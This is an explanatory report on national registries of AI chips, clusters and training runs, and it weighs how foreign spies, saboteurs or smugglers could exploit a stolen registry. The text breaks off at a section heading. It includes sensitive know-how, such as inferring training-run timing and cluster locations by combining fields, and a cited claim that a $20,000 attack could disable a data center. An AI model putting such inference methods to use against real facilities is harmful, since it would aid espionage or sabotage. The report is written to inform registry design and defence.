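# Central government registries of AI computing power as targets for espionage and breach

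## What a compute registry records and why it might be stolen

A compute registry records AI chips, the clusters companies build from them, or the training runs those clusters carry out, along with who controls each. A government keeps the registry or has someone else keep it. Any body that stores such records, whether an agency, a chip maker, a cloud company or an AI developer, is a holder. A registry whose full records are in one database under one holder is a central register. Regulators want registries to enforce export controls and safety rules. Critics say a foreign intelligence service would break in and steal a map of the country's AI capacity. The United States has so far run one mandatory survey of AI developers, drafted a rule for regular reporting that lost its mandate, and attached reporting duties to some chip exports.

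### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. In 2023, when the magazine Asterisk published an early proposal for a chip registry, Nvidia's leading models cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each.

A leading AI model is too large to fit on one chip, so developers connect thousands of chips in a data center with fast cables. The chips must constantly exchange results, and any delay between them holds up the whole set. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to train one model together.

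A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, about 10²⁶ for the largest models. The result is a file of numbers called the model's weights, and a thief who copies that file has the model.

People who want to regulate AI often start with the hardware because chips are easier to track than software and data, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the advanced ones when the Asterisk proposal appeared. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove.

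### Why governments want the record

Smuggling is the most immediate reason to keep a registry. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some buyers evade the rules by ordering through third countries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025), American officials asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to ensure that servers reached the data centers that had ordered them and were not shipped elsewhere. A month earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving alleged illegal chip exports. With a list of serial numbers and approved sites, an inspector could check whether the chips in a data center are supposed to be there, instead of relying only on the seller's paperwork.

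A registry also helps regulators enforce safety rules that apply only to very large training runs, which is hard to do without knowing who has enough chips for one. Owning the chips does not mean a company is doing a large run, because it may spread 50,000 chips over hundreds of small projects. Asterisk therefore paired the chip list with a duty to preregister large runs. The developer, the data center or both would declare in advance what they meant to train, which safety measures were in place and which tests they would carry out.

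The third use is planning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave this reason when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wanted to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether the defense industry could rely on them and whether the government should encourage development.

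### The fields of a registry

Between them the two proposals cover most of what a registry could hold.

| Field | What an entry would contain | Proposed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | The manufacturer's unique number for each chip | Asterisk |
| Owner | The current owner, each transfer, and whether the chip is damaged or retired | Asterisk |
| Site | The location of each large cluster | Federal Register |
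| Cluster size | Total computing power, in operations per second | Federal Register |
| Network speed | Whether the links between machines exceed a set data rate | Federal Register |
| Planned training runs | What a developer intends to train, and when | Both |
| Security measures | Physical and digital protection of the training process and the weights | Federal Register |

Nobody has proposed all seven together, and the risk depends a good deal on which are chosen. A registry of serial numbers and owners would be long, with a row for every chip that changes each time the chip is sold. A registry of clusters, plans and security measures might fit on a few hundred pages, but each page would be far more valuable to a spy. It is also unsettled who would hold the registry. Asterisk described a government agency as the most plausible holder, but also mentioned an international agency, an industry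 association and an independent watchdog.

### The 2024 proposal

The BIS draft of September 11, 2024 is the most concrete American plan for a registry of clusters and training runs. It grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and it used powers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Two kinds of activity would have triggered a report:

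- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a cluster whose machines connect at more than 300 gigabits per second and whose theoretical maximum exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second

The cluster threshold is easier to picture in chips. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly Nvidia's H100, in the number format common for training) gives

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁵, or about 100,000 chips.

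At the 2023 prices above, the chips alone would cost $1 billion to $4 billion. With faster chips that each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40,000 would be enough. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Real training gets perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so a month is more realistic.

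Few organizations could afford computing power on this scale in 2024, and BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected the number to grow, although it could have raised the thresholds to keep the list short. A thief who copied this register would have learned about a few very large firms, but nothing about the many thousands of chips in smaller clusters.

Every quarter, companies above a threshold would have emailed BIS a notice covering their plans for the next six months. BIS would have learned little from the notice beyond which companies had such plans. It would then have sent questions, which companies had 30 days to answer. The answers would have contained the sensitive material: current and planned training activities, who owned and possessed the weights, how the company protected its training and weights against sophisticated attackers, and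 what its testers had found when they tried to make the model do dangerous things. The executive order also required the location and total computing power of each large cluster. The draft's list of questions did not mention location, but BIS could have added topics.

The government already had some of this information. On January 26, 2024, BIS had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it identified as likely developers, and the quarterly reports were to update their answers. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The only safeguard the draft specified was a legal one. The Defense Production Act restricts officials from publishing or disclosing what companies submit, but this restriction does not stop an intruder.

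### Villasenor's objection

John Villasenor had warned ten months earlier that the reports would themselves create a danger. His Brookings commentary, *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023), came out about three weeks after the order.

Part of the argument is that a government file describing how each leading developer guards its model weights would make the weights easier to steal. A company's defenses work partly because intruders have to guess at them, so companies would weaken their defenses by reporting them. The file would also become a target, since it would show thieves how to reach the computers that store the weights.

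A state could also use the list for sabotage. To be able to disable American computing in a conflict, it would need to know where the large clusters are and how much each one matters, which is what the order required companies to report. Villasenor points out that such a state would copy the list out of the government's systems well before the conflict, so as to have the option later.

Villasenor doubted that the government would protect a compute registry as well as its value warrants, because other government data had been breached. A foreign state had reportedly taken data on tens of millions of people from the federal personnel office in the mid-2010s. Two weeks before the commentary appeared, the state of Maine had disclosed a breach affecting about 1.3 million people, nearly as many as live there. Villasenor did not blame the staff, who often work with outdated technology, small security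 budgets and insecure products from outside suppliers. Some agencies have to accept the risk of a breach, since a tax agency can't collect taxes without tax records, but Villasenor saw no comparable need for a detailed federal database of privately owned computers and models.

The advice was that the Commerce Department should write its rules assuming foreign states will steal whatever companies report. It should therefore ask only for very general information that would be of little use to an attacker.

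The argument about theft seems the stronger of the two. Hardly anyone outside a company knows its security measures in detail, so an attacker would learn something new from a stolen description. A list of sites is worth stealing only to the extent that the attacker could not have compiled it from other sources, and Villasenor did not examine that. The precedents are also an imperfect match, because both involved personal data on huge numbers of people, which many employees need to consult every day, while answers from 15 companies could in principle be kept on a computer with no outside connection. But the 2024 draft did little to meet the objection, since it kept the questions about security measures, asked for detail and left decisions about storage for later.

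### Secrecy, tampering and loss of access

Villasenor wrote only about theft of the records. A registry can fail in two other ways, and a design that protects against one failure may do little to prevent another.

Loss of secrecy means that someone without the right to see the records reads or copies them. An intruder can cause it, as can a careless official or contractor who leaves a file exposed. The loss is permanent because, although a company can pay to change its locks after a theft, it cannot move a data center whose location has leaked.

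Tampering with the records would interest a smuggler more than a saboteur. Suppose a dealer has diverted a thousand chips to a forbidden buyer. If an accomplice can mark those serial numbers as damaged and retired, the chips drop out of the count and no inspector looks for them. The registry's holder can restore the records from a clean copy, but only if someone notices the change.

Loss of access means the holder cannot use its own records because an attacker has deleted them, encrypted them or taken the system offline. Export officers could not then check a shipment against the register, perhaps while a smuggler was trying to move one. An outage of a few days would hardly have mattered for the quarterly reports of 2024.

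### The position in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the mandate behind the BIS proposal. The rules now in force produce separate filings about particular transactions. Unlike a registry, these filings don't let an official look up a chip or a cluster and find out who has it now. They show what an exporter sent to whom on a certain date, and the hardware may have changed hands by the next week.

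The newest of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives certain reports. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), and BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Because the rule covers only exports, it doesn't apply to clusters that American companies build in the United States with chips bought there, so most of the largest sites on Villasenor's imagined target list would be missing from the reports.

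The same rule restricts data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 750 of the chips in the earlier calculation, running at 16 bits, would reach that limit, compared with 100,000 in the 2024 draft. To comply, exporters and data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, so many private companies will also hold sensitive records.

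Governments also collect details about chips and their users through other filings. A January BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for licenses to sell certain chips to China to list remote users in China and several other countries. Malaysia's form, in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1*, has fields for the chip's model, maker, origin, quantity and intended use.

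Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act would require some way to verify the location of exported AI chips, such as inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defense bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signaled support for a group of chip bills. The final text of the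 defense bill was still under negotiation in early December.

Section 6(c) of the Chip Security Act, in the version that a House committee passed in March, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a registry of the location and end user of every advanced chip that leaves the country, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants Congress to make the registry compulsory because it would help to enforce the export rules now and could help to verify an international treaty on AI later.

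## What an adversary would learn from a stolen registry

The harm from a stolen registry depends on which fields it contains, because a spy, a saboteur and a smuggler would look for different things. It also depends on how much the thief could have learned from other sources.

### Five uses for the records

A foreign government could use the stolen registry to estimate how much AI a rival can build. The government would add up the cluster sizes for each owner, check the network speeds to see which clusters could train one large model, and read the planned training runs to judge how soon new models will arrive. Serial numbers and security measures would add nothing to this estimate.

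To choose a missile target, an attacker needs the site and the cluster size, which together show which buildings matter most. Covert sabotage also requires knowing which part of the building to damage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. According to Gladstone, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Many critical parts come mostly from China, and buyers wait years for some of them. Officials and operators also told Gladstone about an attack on one component of an American AI data center, which would have shut the whole site for months if it had succeeded. No proposed registry would list transformers or spare parts, but the security field might well describe how a site protects its power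 and cooling. The schedule of training runs would show when an outage would do the most harm.

A thief who wants model weights would most want to know who has them, when the next model will be finished, and how each company protects its systems. The think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them hard to copy out unnoticed. The thief would therefore gain an advantage from knowing which developer monitors its outgoing traffic least carefully.

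A spy could also get close to the weights by renting space in the same data center. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) discusses colocation, where several companies keep their servers in one building. More than 90 percent of public data centers work this way, and they hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A tenant or a maintenance contractor could plant a listening device a few inches from a rival's machines. But the spy has to pick the right building, and landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. The registry that the Chip Security Act would allow would help a spy find it, because it would list the location and end user of each exported chip. It would also cover the countries where Shah and Feldman think tampering is easiest.

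A smuggler would want the registry's records of serial numbers, owners and transfers, and would have no use for training plans. With those records, the smuggler could forge sales papers that match the registry and see which chips the regulator believes are damaged or retired.

Finally, an adversary could use a stolen registry to learn what the government does not know. Suppose a Chinese company secretly controls 3,000 chips in Malaysia through a front company. The registry would show whether the regulator had identified the real owner or listed the front as an ordinary local cloud provider. If the regulator had identified the owner, the company could move the chips before an inspector arrived. Only the regulator's own records would show this, although the published rules reveal some of what the government does not know. The 2024 draft, for example, showed that BIS would not ask about clusters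 below 10²⁰ operations per second.

### RAND's test for sensitive information

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies took maps and other geographic data off their websites, fearing that terrorists would use them. The agency now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then asked the research organization RAND to work out which data was dangerous. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), assesses each dataset by whether it would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

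Information for choosing and locating a target was abundant in phone books, on road maps and from the roadside. Public sources contained little of what an attacker needs to plan the assault itself, such as the internal layout, weak points and current guard routine.

RAND's staff searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to give away something about sensitive places. At first glance its geographic experts thought 493 of them might contain something relevant. Its targeting experts then rated how useful each one would really be:

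- high, meaning the attacker could not carry out the attack without it: no datasets
- medium, meaning it could help but the attacker could manage without it: 36 datasets
- low, meaning it would be nice to have: 205 datasets
- very low or none: the remaining 388

Next they marked a dataset down if an attacker could find similar information in many other places. The federal inventory of toxic chemical releases, for instance, scored low on usefulness and high on alternatives, so its overall significance was very low. Only four datasets, or 0.6 percent, were rated both useful and hard to replace. Agencies had already withdrawn all four or put them behind passwords. The agencies had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which scored above low.

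RAND's third test weighs security against what the public would lose if information were withheld. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) points out that boaters need accurate charts and emergency planners need accurate maps. Nobody proposes to publish a compute registry, so the equivalent loss is what regulators could not do if they left a field out.

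RAND's method applies to a compute registry better than its reassuring 0.6 percent figure does. RAND examined only information that agencies were offering to the public and excluded classified and withheld records, whereas much of a registry would be information that companies keep private. It also rated each dataset separately, without considering what an attacker could infer by combining several.

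### What outsiders can already see

Outsiders have already published much of what a spy would learn about large data centers from a stolen register of sites. The research group Epoch AI launched a public database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. It now lists 96 sites around the world, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

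Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 30 to 79 percent, because nobody knows the world total exactly.

The search for a site often begins with a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found likely buildings and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. AI data centers are easy to tell from warehouses because they have rows of cooling units and backup generators, and a large electrical substation.

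The cooling units also reveal the size of the operation. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers count the units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, gives the number of chips. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 megawatts.

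An American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The application may state the number of generators, the power of each, the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned, and many local governments put these documents online. Epoch uses these permits, along with tax agreements and announcements from grid operators, who have to plan for large new customers.

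The researchers tested the cooling model on sites where they had another figure for comparison, and its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. They had adjusted the model using the same data, so it is probably less accurate than these results suggest. More broadly, they estimate that a site's power figure will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Errors can be much larger if the analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

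A saboteur would most want to find the largest sites, which Epoch AI ranks publicly. It measures each site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its performance.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
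| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 |

Epoch counts arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. On this measure, the 2024 reporting threshold equals about 50,000 H100s, and every site in the table has more than twelve times that much computing power. A high threshold therefore fills a register with the sites that outsiders can see best. If Congress or BIS lowered the threshold, the register would include many smaller sites that are not on any public map, and the location field would be more valuable to an adversary.

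Secrecy on the ground does not prevent satellite tracking. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Epoch judged that one building had started operating because a satellite image showed fans blurred by motion and cars parked outside. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells its own satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A state with its own reconnaissance satellites could presumably do at least as well.

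### What stays hidden

Satellites show how much power a building can use, but not who uses the computers inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* can say only that the chips at one large site in Inner Mongolia possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tenants are hard to identify in the United States too, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power and often keep the details secret.

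Public estimates of individual developers' computing power are loose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI at between 1.25 and 2.2 million. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear which developer had more. A registry that recorded users as well as owners would show which had more, but it would be only a modest improvement for an adversary that wants to know roughly how far behind it is.

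Exact chip counts are hard to get from outside because Epoch usually has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Outsiders also can't be sure that neighboring buildings share a network fast enough to work as one cluster. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without any obvious cooling fans on the outside. The many sites under 100 megawatts get less attention from the press and from Epoch.

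Satellite images can't show who controls a shell company, and a stolen registry may not either. If the company fills in the form and nobody checks it, the entry is worth no more to an adversary than an ordinary business listing. The entry becomes valuable when investigators have identified the real owner and recorded the name.

Plans for future hardware sometimes leak. TechNode (2026) relayed a report, sourced to people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users' requests rather than to train models. An adversary gets such leaks by luck, but a register would provide the same kind of information about every company at regular intervals.

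The timing of particular training runs leaks less often, and a data center's cooling fans look the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Security measures are the best-hidden details in a registry.

### Attacks on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. It was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirates cloud region.

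*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that Iran very probably meant to hit the data centers, but that it is highly unlikely Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where each client's work runs, and they can move that work between sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that one aim of the attack was to find out what role the sites played.

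Iran apparently did not need to know more than that. It wanted to frighten investors and make the war more damaging for America's Gulf allies, and almost any large American data center would do. RAND had similarly found in 2004 that an attacker who lacks details about one target picks another or uses a cruder weapon.

Iran's later threats also relied on well-known places. Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that the news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 targets, many of them company offices. Tasnim cited involvement in AI or regional cloud services as the reason for including most of the sites. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), a Revolutionary Guards general released a video on April 3 that used satellite imagery of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The video presented the campus as a site that Google had hidden from its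 maps and Iran had uncovered, but OpenAI's partners had announced the project in May 2025, as TechSpot notes.

In October 2026, after Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and then one that Sberbank was building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* links to a Yandex blog post that gives the locations of the company's three supercomputers, all in the data centers that Ukraine struck. The supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, which Russia will struggle to replace.

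Ukraine hit sites that made up roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, and repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost 3 percent of the cloud customer data that the strikes affected.

So Ukraine did not need a secret registry, and there is no public sign that Iran used one. A registry might have helped Iran choose between buildings. If it had named the users of each cluster, Iran could have aimed at the developer whose loss would hurt the United States most. Even then, a registry of AI chips and training runs would not have shown where the military's ordinary cloud services were running.

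These cases also all involve drones in wartime. A state that wanted to disable an American data center in peacetime without being caught would need details about components and guards, which RAND found to be scarce. A stolen file on security measures could help it considerably.

### How quickly the records age

A schedule of training runs goes out of date within weeks. A run at the 2024 threshold would take roughly a month on a cluster that barely qualified and less on a bigger one, and the date of a finished run is useless to a saboteur. The notices BIS proposed would have covered six months, so even an up-to-date copy would not have helped anyone time an attack after that.

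Chip counts last for months. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in March 2026 and 81,000 in August, so a count from March would have been less than a quarter of the true figure five months later. At the top end, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace the largest entry in a year-old register would be only about 30 percent as large as the current record:

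2^(−12/7) ≈ 0.30

At the same growth rate, an exact count for a site would be too low by a factor of 1.4 after about three and a half months. Epoch's power estimates are usually at least that accurate, so from then on a spy could do as well with a new satellite image. The count for a site that has stopped growing could stay accurate for years.

An adversary would gain little from a stolen record of a finished data center's location, which stays accurate for decades but is usually public for just as long. The registry would be more useful for a site that a company has chosen but not started to build. That location would stay secret at most until construction appears in satellite images, and Epoch finds that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years.

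The serial numbers in a stolen registry would stay accurate for the life of each chip, but an owner's name would be correct only until the next sale. A company that learns of the theft can change its passwords and guard rotas in days, while a weakness in a building's design may remain for years. One of Gladstone's authors warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the required level of security.

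All this assumes that the thief makes one copy and leaves. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. An intruder who stayed in a registry this way would see every update when officials did, so the ageing of the data would offer no protection.

### Scoring the fields

The table applies RAND's two questions to the fields a registry might hold. The scores are judgments, as RAND's were. Each score assumes the adversary who would gain the most from that field. A field scores highest if it is very useful and there are few other ways to learn it.

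| Field | Usefulness | Other sources | Marginal value | Loses value in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site, large cluster | Medium | Many | Very low | Decades |
| Site, small or secret cluster | Medium | Few | Medium | Decades |
| Cluster size | Medium | Some | Low | Months |
| Network speed | Low | Few | Low | Years |
| Registered owner | Low | Many for large sites | Very low to low | At the next sale |
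| Real owner or end user | Medium | Few | Medium | Months to years |
| Serial number | Medium, for smugglers | Few | Medium | Years |
| Planned training runs | Medium | Few | Medium | Weeks |
| Security measures | High | Very few | High | Days to years |

Only information about security measures gets a high score. Even that score is debatable under RAND's strict definition, since thieves have stolen from AI companies without a file on their defenses. But knowing which defenses to expect could decide whether an attempted theft from a well-defended company succeeds.

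Small sites also deserve some caution. Each matters less than a giant one, so a medium rating seems high enough for a commercial cluster of a few thousand chips. A secret government cluster would rate higher, but it would be strange to list one in an ordinary civilian register.

An adversary could also learn what the government does not know by checking what is missing from the registry, such as its own smuggled chips. It would need the complete registry to do this, because chips missing from a stolen half might be listed in the other half. The table has no row for this kind of knowledge because it can't be learned from any single field.

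## How harmless records become sensitive when combined

Records that reveal little individually can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the mosaic effect, and anyone who rates a registry one field at a time, as RAND rated its datasets, will miss it. A thief can combine records within the registry, combine them with outside data, or compare an old copy of the registry with a newer one.

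### Joining records within the registry

The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

operations = chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run actually achieves. Chips multiplied by speed per chip is the cluster size that a registry would record. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the 2024 threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

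10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

Anyone with the registry can work out the scale of a run from the size of the developer's cluster and the day the run begins, two facts the developer might think safe to report even if it keeps the scale to itself. For example, if the cluster's size implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and the run starts on March 1, it will pass 10²⁶ operations around March 30.

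The run could continue past that date and end up twice as large. To work out when it must end, the thief needs more information, which another row of the registry may supply. If the same cluster is due to start its next run on May 1, the March run can last at most 61 days and can't exceed about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Leaving a field out does not necessarily hide it, because the formula can be solved for the missing value. Suppose a registry omits chip counts but records that a company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in 60 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilization, the company must have used about 145,000 chips.

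The thief has to guess the utilization. The 29-day estimate becomes 39 days if utilization is actually 30 percent, and 23 days if it is 50 percent. Such a forecast would be too imprecise for a saboteur who wanted to strike in the last days of a run, but good enough for an analyst who wants to know in which quarter a rival's model will be ready.

The analyst could also put a public estimate of the cluster's size into the formula. If that estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.4, the result could be anywhere from 21 to 41 days instead of 29. Knowing the exact size therefore helps a little, but knowing the start date helps much more because it can't be seen in satellite photos.

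Some combinations reveal sensitive information without any arithmetic. For example, a thief could match the schedule of training runs to the security measures and list the companies that are about to finish a model and have weak defenses.

### Joining the registry to outside data

In November 2017 Strava, a company whose app records runs and bike rides, released a world map of its users' exercise. The map combined more than 1 billion activities from 27 million people, according to the journalist Eileen Guo. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that American military bases stood out on it.

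Fortune (2018) contrasts war zones with North America and Europe, where fitness trackers are common and leave tracks everywhere. Where few local people use them, a bright loop in the desert is probably from soldiers jogging around their camp, so the map could reveal a base without labeling it.

Most of the military bases were already visible in satellite images, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018). Strava's exercise data also showed what people did there, including the patrol path of a single soldier who had left the app running. The data revealed at least one large base that was missing from Google's and Apple's satellite views. Jogging routes clearly showed that base's internal layout, according to a Guardian report quoted in FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map*.

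Epoch AI's map of data centers shows the buildings, and a stolen registry would add who uses them and for what. Leaving addresses out of the registry would not protect it, because a thief could work them out from the map. Suppose an entry has no address but names Amazon as the owner and gives a cluster size equal to 800,000 H100s. That is probably the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, the only Amazon site among the five largest on Epoch's list. The thief could then connect the rest of the entry, such as the end user or the security measures, to that address.

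Intelligence services reportedly combine data on a much larger scale. Around 2013, American officials noticed that Chinese agents were quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as the officers cleared passport control. Three former officials described the pattern in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*.

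CIA officials came to believe that Chinese intelligence had combined several collections of data. Chinese hackers had stolen the US government's personnel files, along with health and travel data. Two former CIA officials recalled that by about 2010 the Chinese services also had databases of flights and passenger lists. Comparing personnel files with passenger lists might expose a supposed diplomat whose postings and travel do not fit the job.

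Gaps in the stolen files may have been just as useful. War on the Rocks points out that some intelligence agencies handle their own security clearances, so an American official missing from the personnel files probably works for one of them. The State Department stopped publishing its register of foreign service officers in 1974 for this reason. The Council on Foreign Relations called the scenario of spies being identified this way scary but questioned whether it was true, partly because the CIA is good at its job.

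The public evidence for all this is secondhand. The officials in Foreign Policy's account had no direct proof and inferred the method from the results. The Washington Times (2015) reported that, according to two unnamed officials, China and Russia were each searching data from the personnel office, the health insurer Anthem and United Airlines. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, said that foreign services had "absolutely" used such data against American operatives. But the details were secret, Fox News reported, and the only loss officials had publicly identified was one network of engineers and scientists who helped undercover operatives.

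There is even less evidence about credit and hotel records. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that the theft from the credit bureau Equifax covered about half of all Americans. The Washington Examiner's *A hypothetical spy story on why China hacked Equifax* suggests that China wanted to find officials with money troubles who might spy for pay, but the story is invented. Lohn also cites a Wired article on Chinese hacking that covers the hotel chain Marriott. Hotel records would show where a traveler stayed, but Foreign Policy's account of the exposed officers mentions only flights and airports.

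It seems that China stole these collections and that American counterintelligence believed China was combining at least some of them. It is not publicly known how many officers China exposed this way or which collection mattered most.

A compute registry would contain few personal details, but it would need to list a contact at each company. A foreign intelligence service that already had credit files could look up which contacts were in debt and approach them. Lohn says China also buys compiled data from commercial vendors, so it could combine a stolen registry with purchased data as well as data its hackers have taken.

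Since April 2025 the United States has restricted transactions that would give foreign adversaries access to government-related data or to Americans' personal data in bulk, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page. The personal data it lists, such as health, financial and location records, is about people rather than hardware, so the restrictions would slow down this kind of combining of records but would not protect a list of clusters.

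### Comparing successive versions

Suppose a government keeps its list of sites secret and publishes only the number of AI chips in each region every quarter. One region goes from 300,000 to 340,000 chips in a quarter when, according to the local newspaper, a single new data center opened:

340,000 − 300,000 = 40,000

Subtracting the previous quarter's regional total from the current one gives about 40,000 chips for the new site, although the government never published a figure for it. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed. If an older site in the region retired 10,000 chips in the same quarter, the new one has about 50,000. If two sites opened, the subtraction gives only their combined size.

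Subtracting known figures from a total reveals the most about small sites. Each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power, so a site with 40,000 would draw about 56 megawatts. An adversary may have no other figure for a site of that size. Rounding the totals more coarsely would make the result less precise.

An adversary that controls a company in the region can learn even more. If only one other company has chips there, the adversary can subtract its own company's count from the regional total to get the other company's count.

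The Register's *All your base are belong to us* (2018) points out that the Strava map could also reveal troop movements if new users appeared near a base. One journalist found faint exercise tracks on Woody Island, a disputed island in the South China Sea, and took them as a sign that China had sent people there as well as fighter jets and missiles.

A thief with two full copies of a registry from different dates could compare them row by row. The Chinese company that secretly controls chips in Malaysia through a front, for example, would learn that investigators had found it, and roughly when, if the owner field contained the front's name in June and the company's own name in September. When a developer reports a new defense in the security field, the thief can guess which weakness the developer has just fixed and check whether other developers still have it.

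### Classifying a compilation

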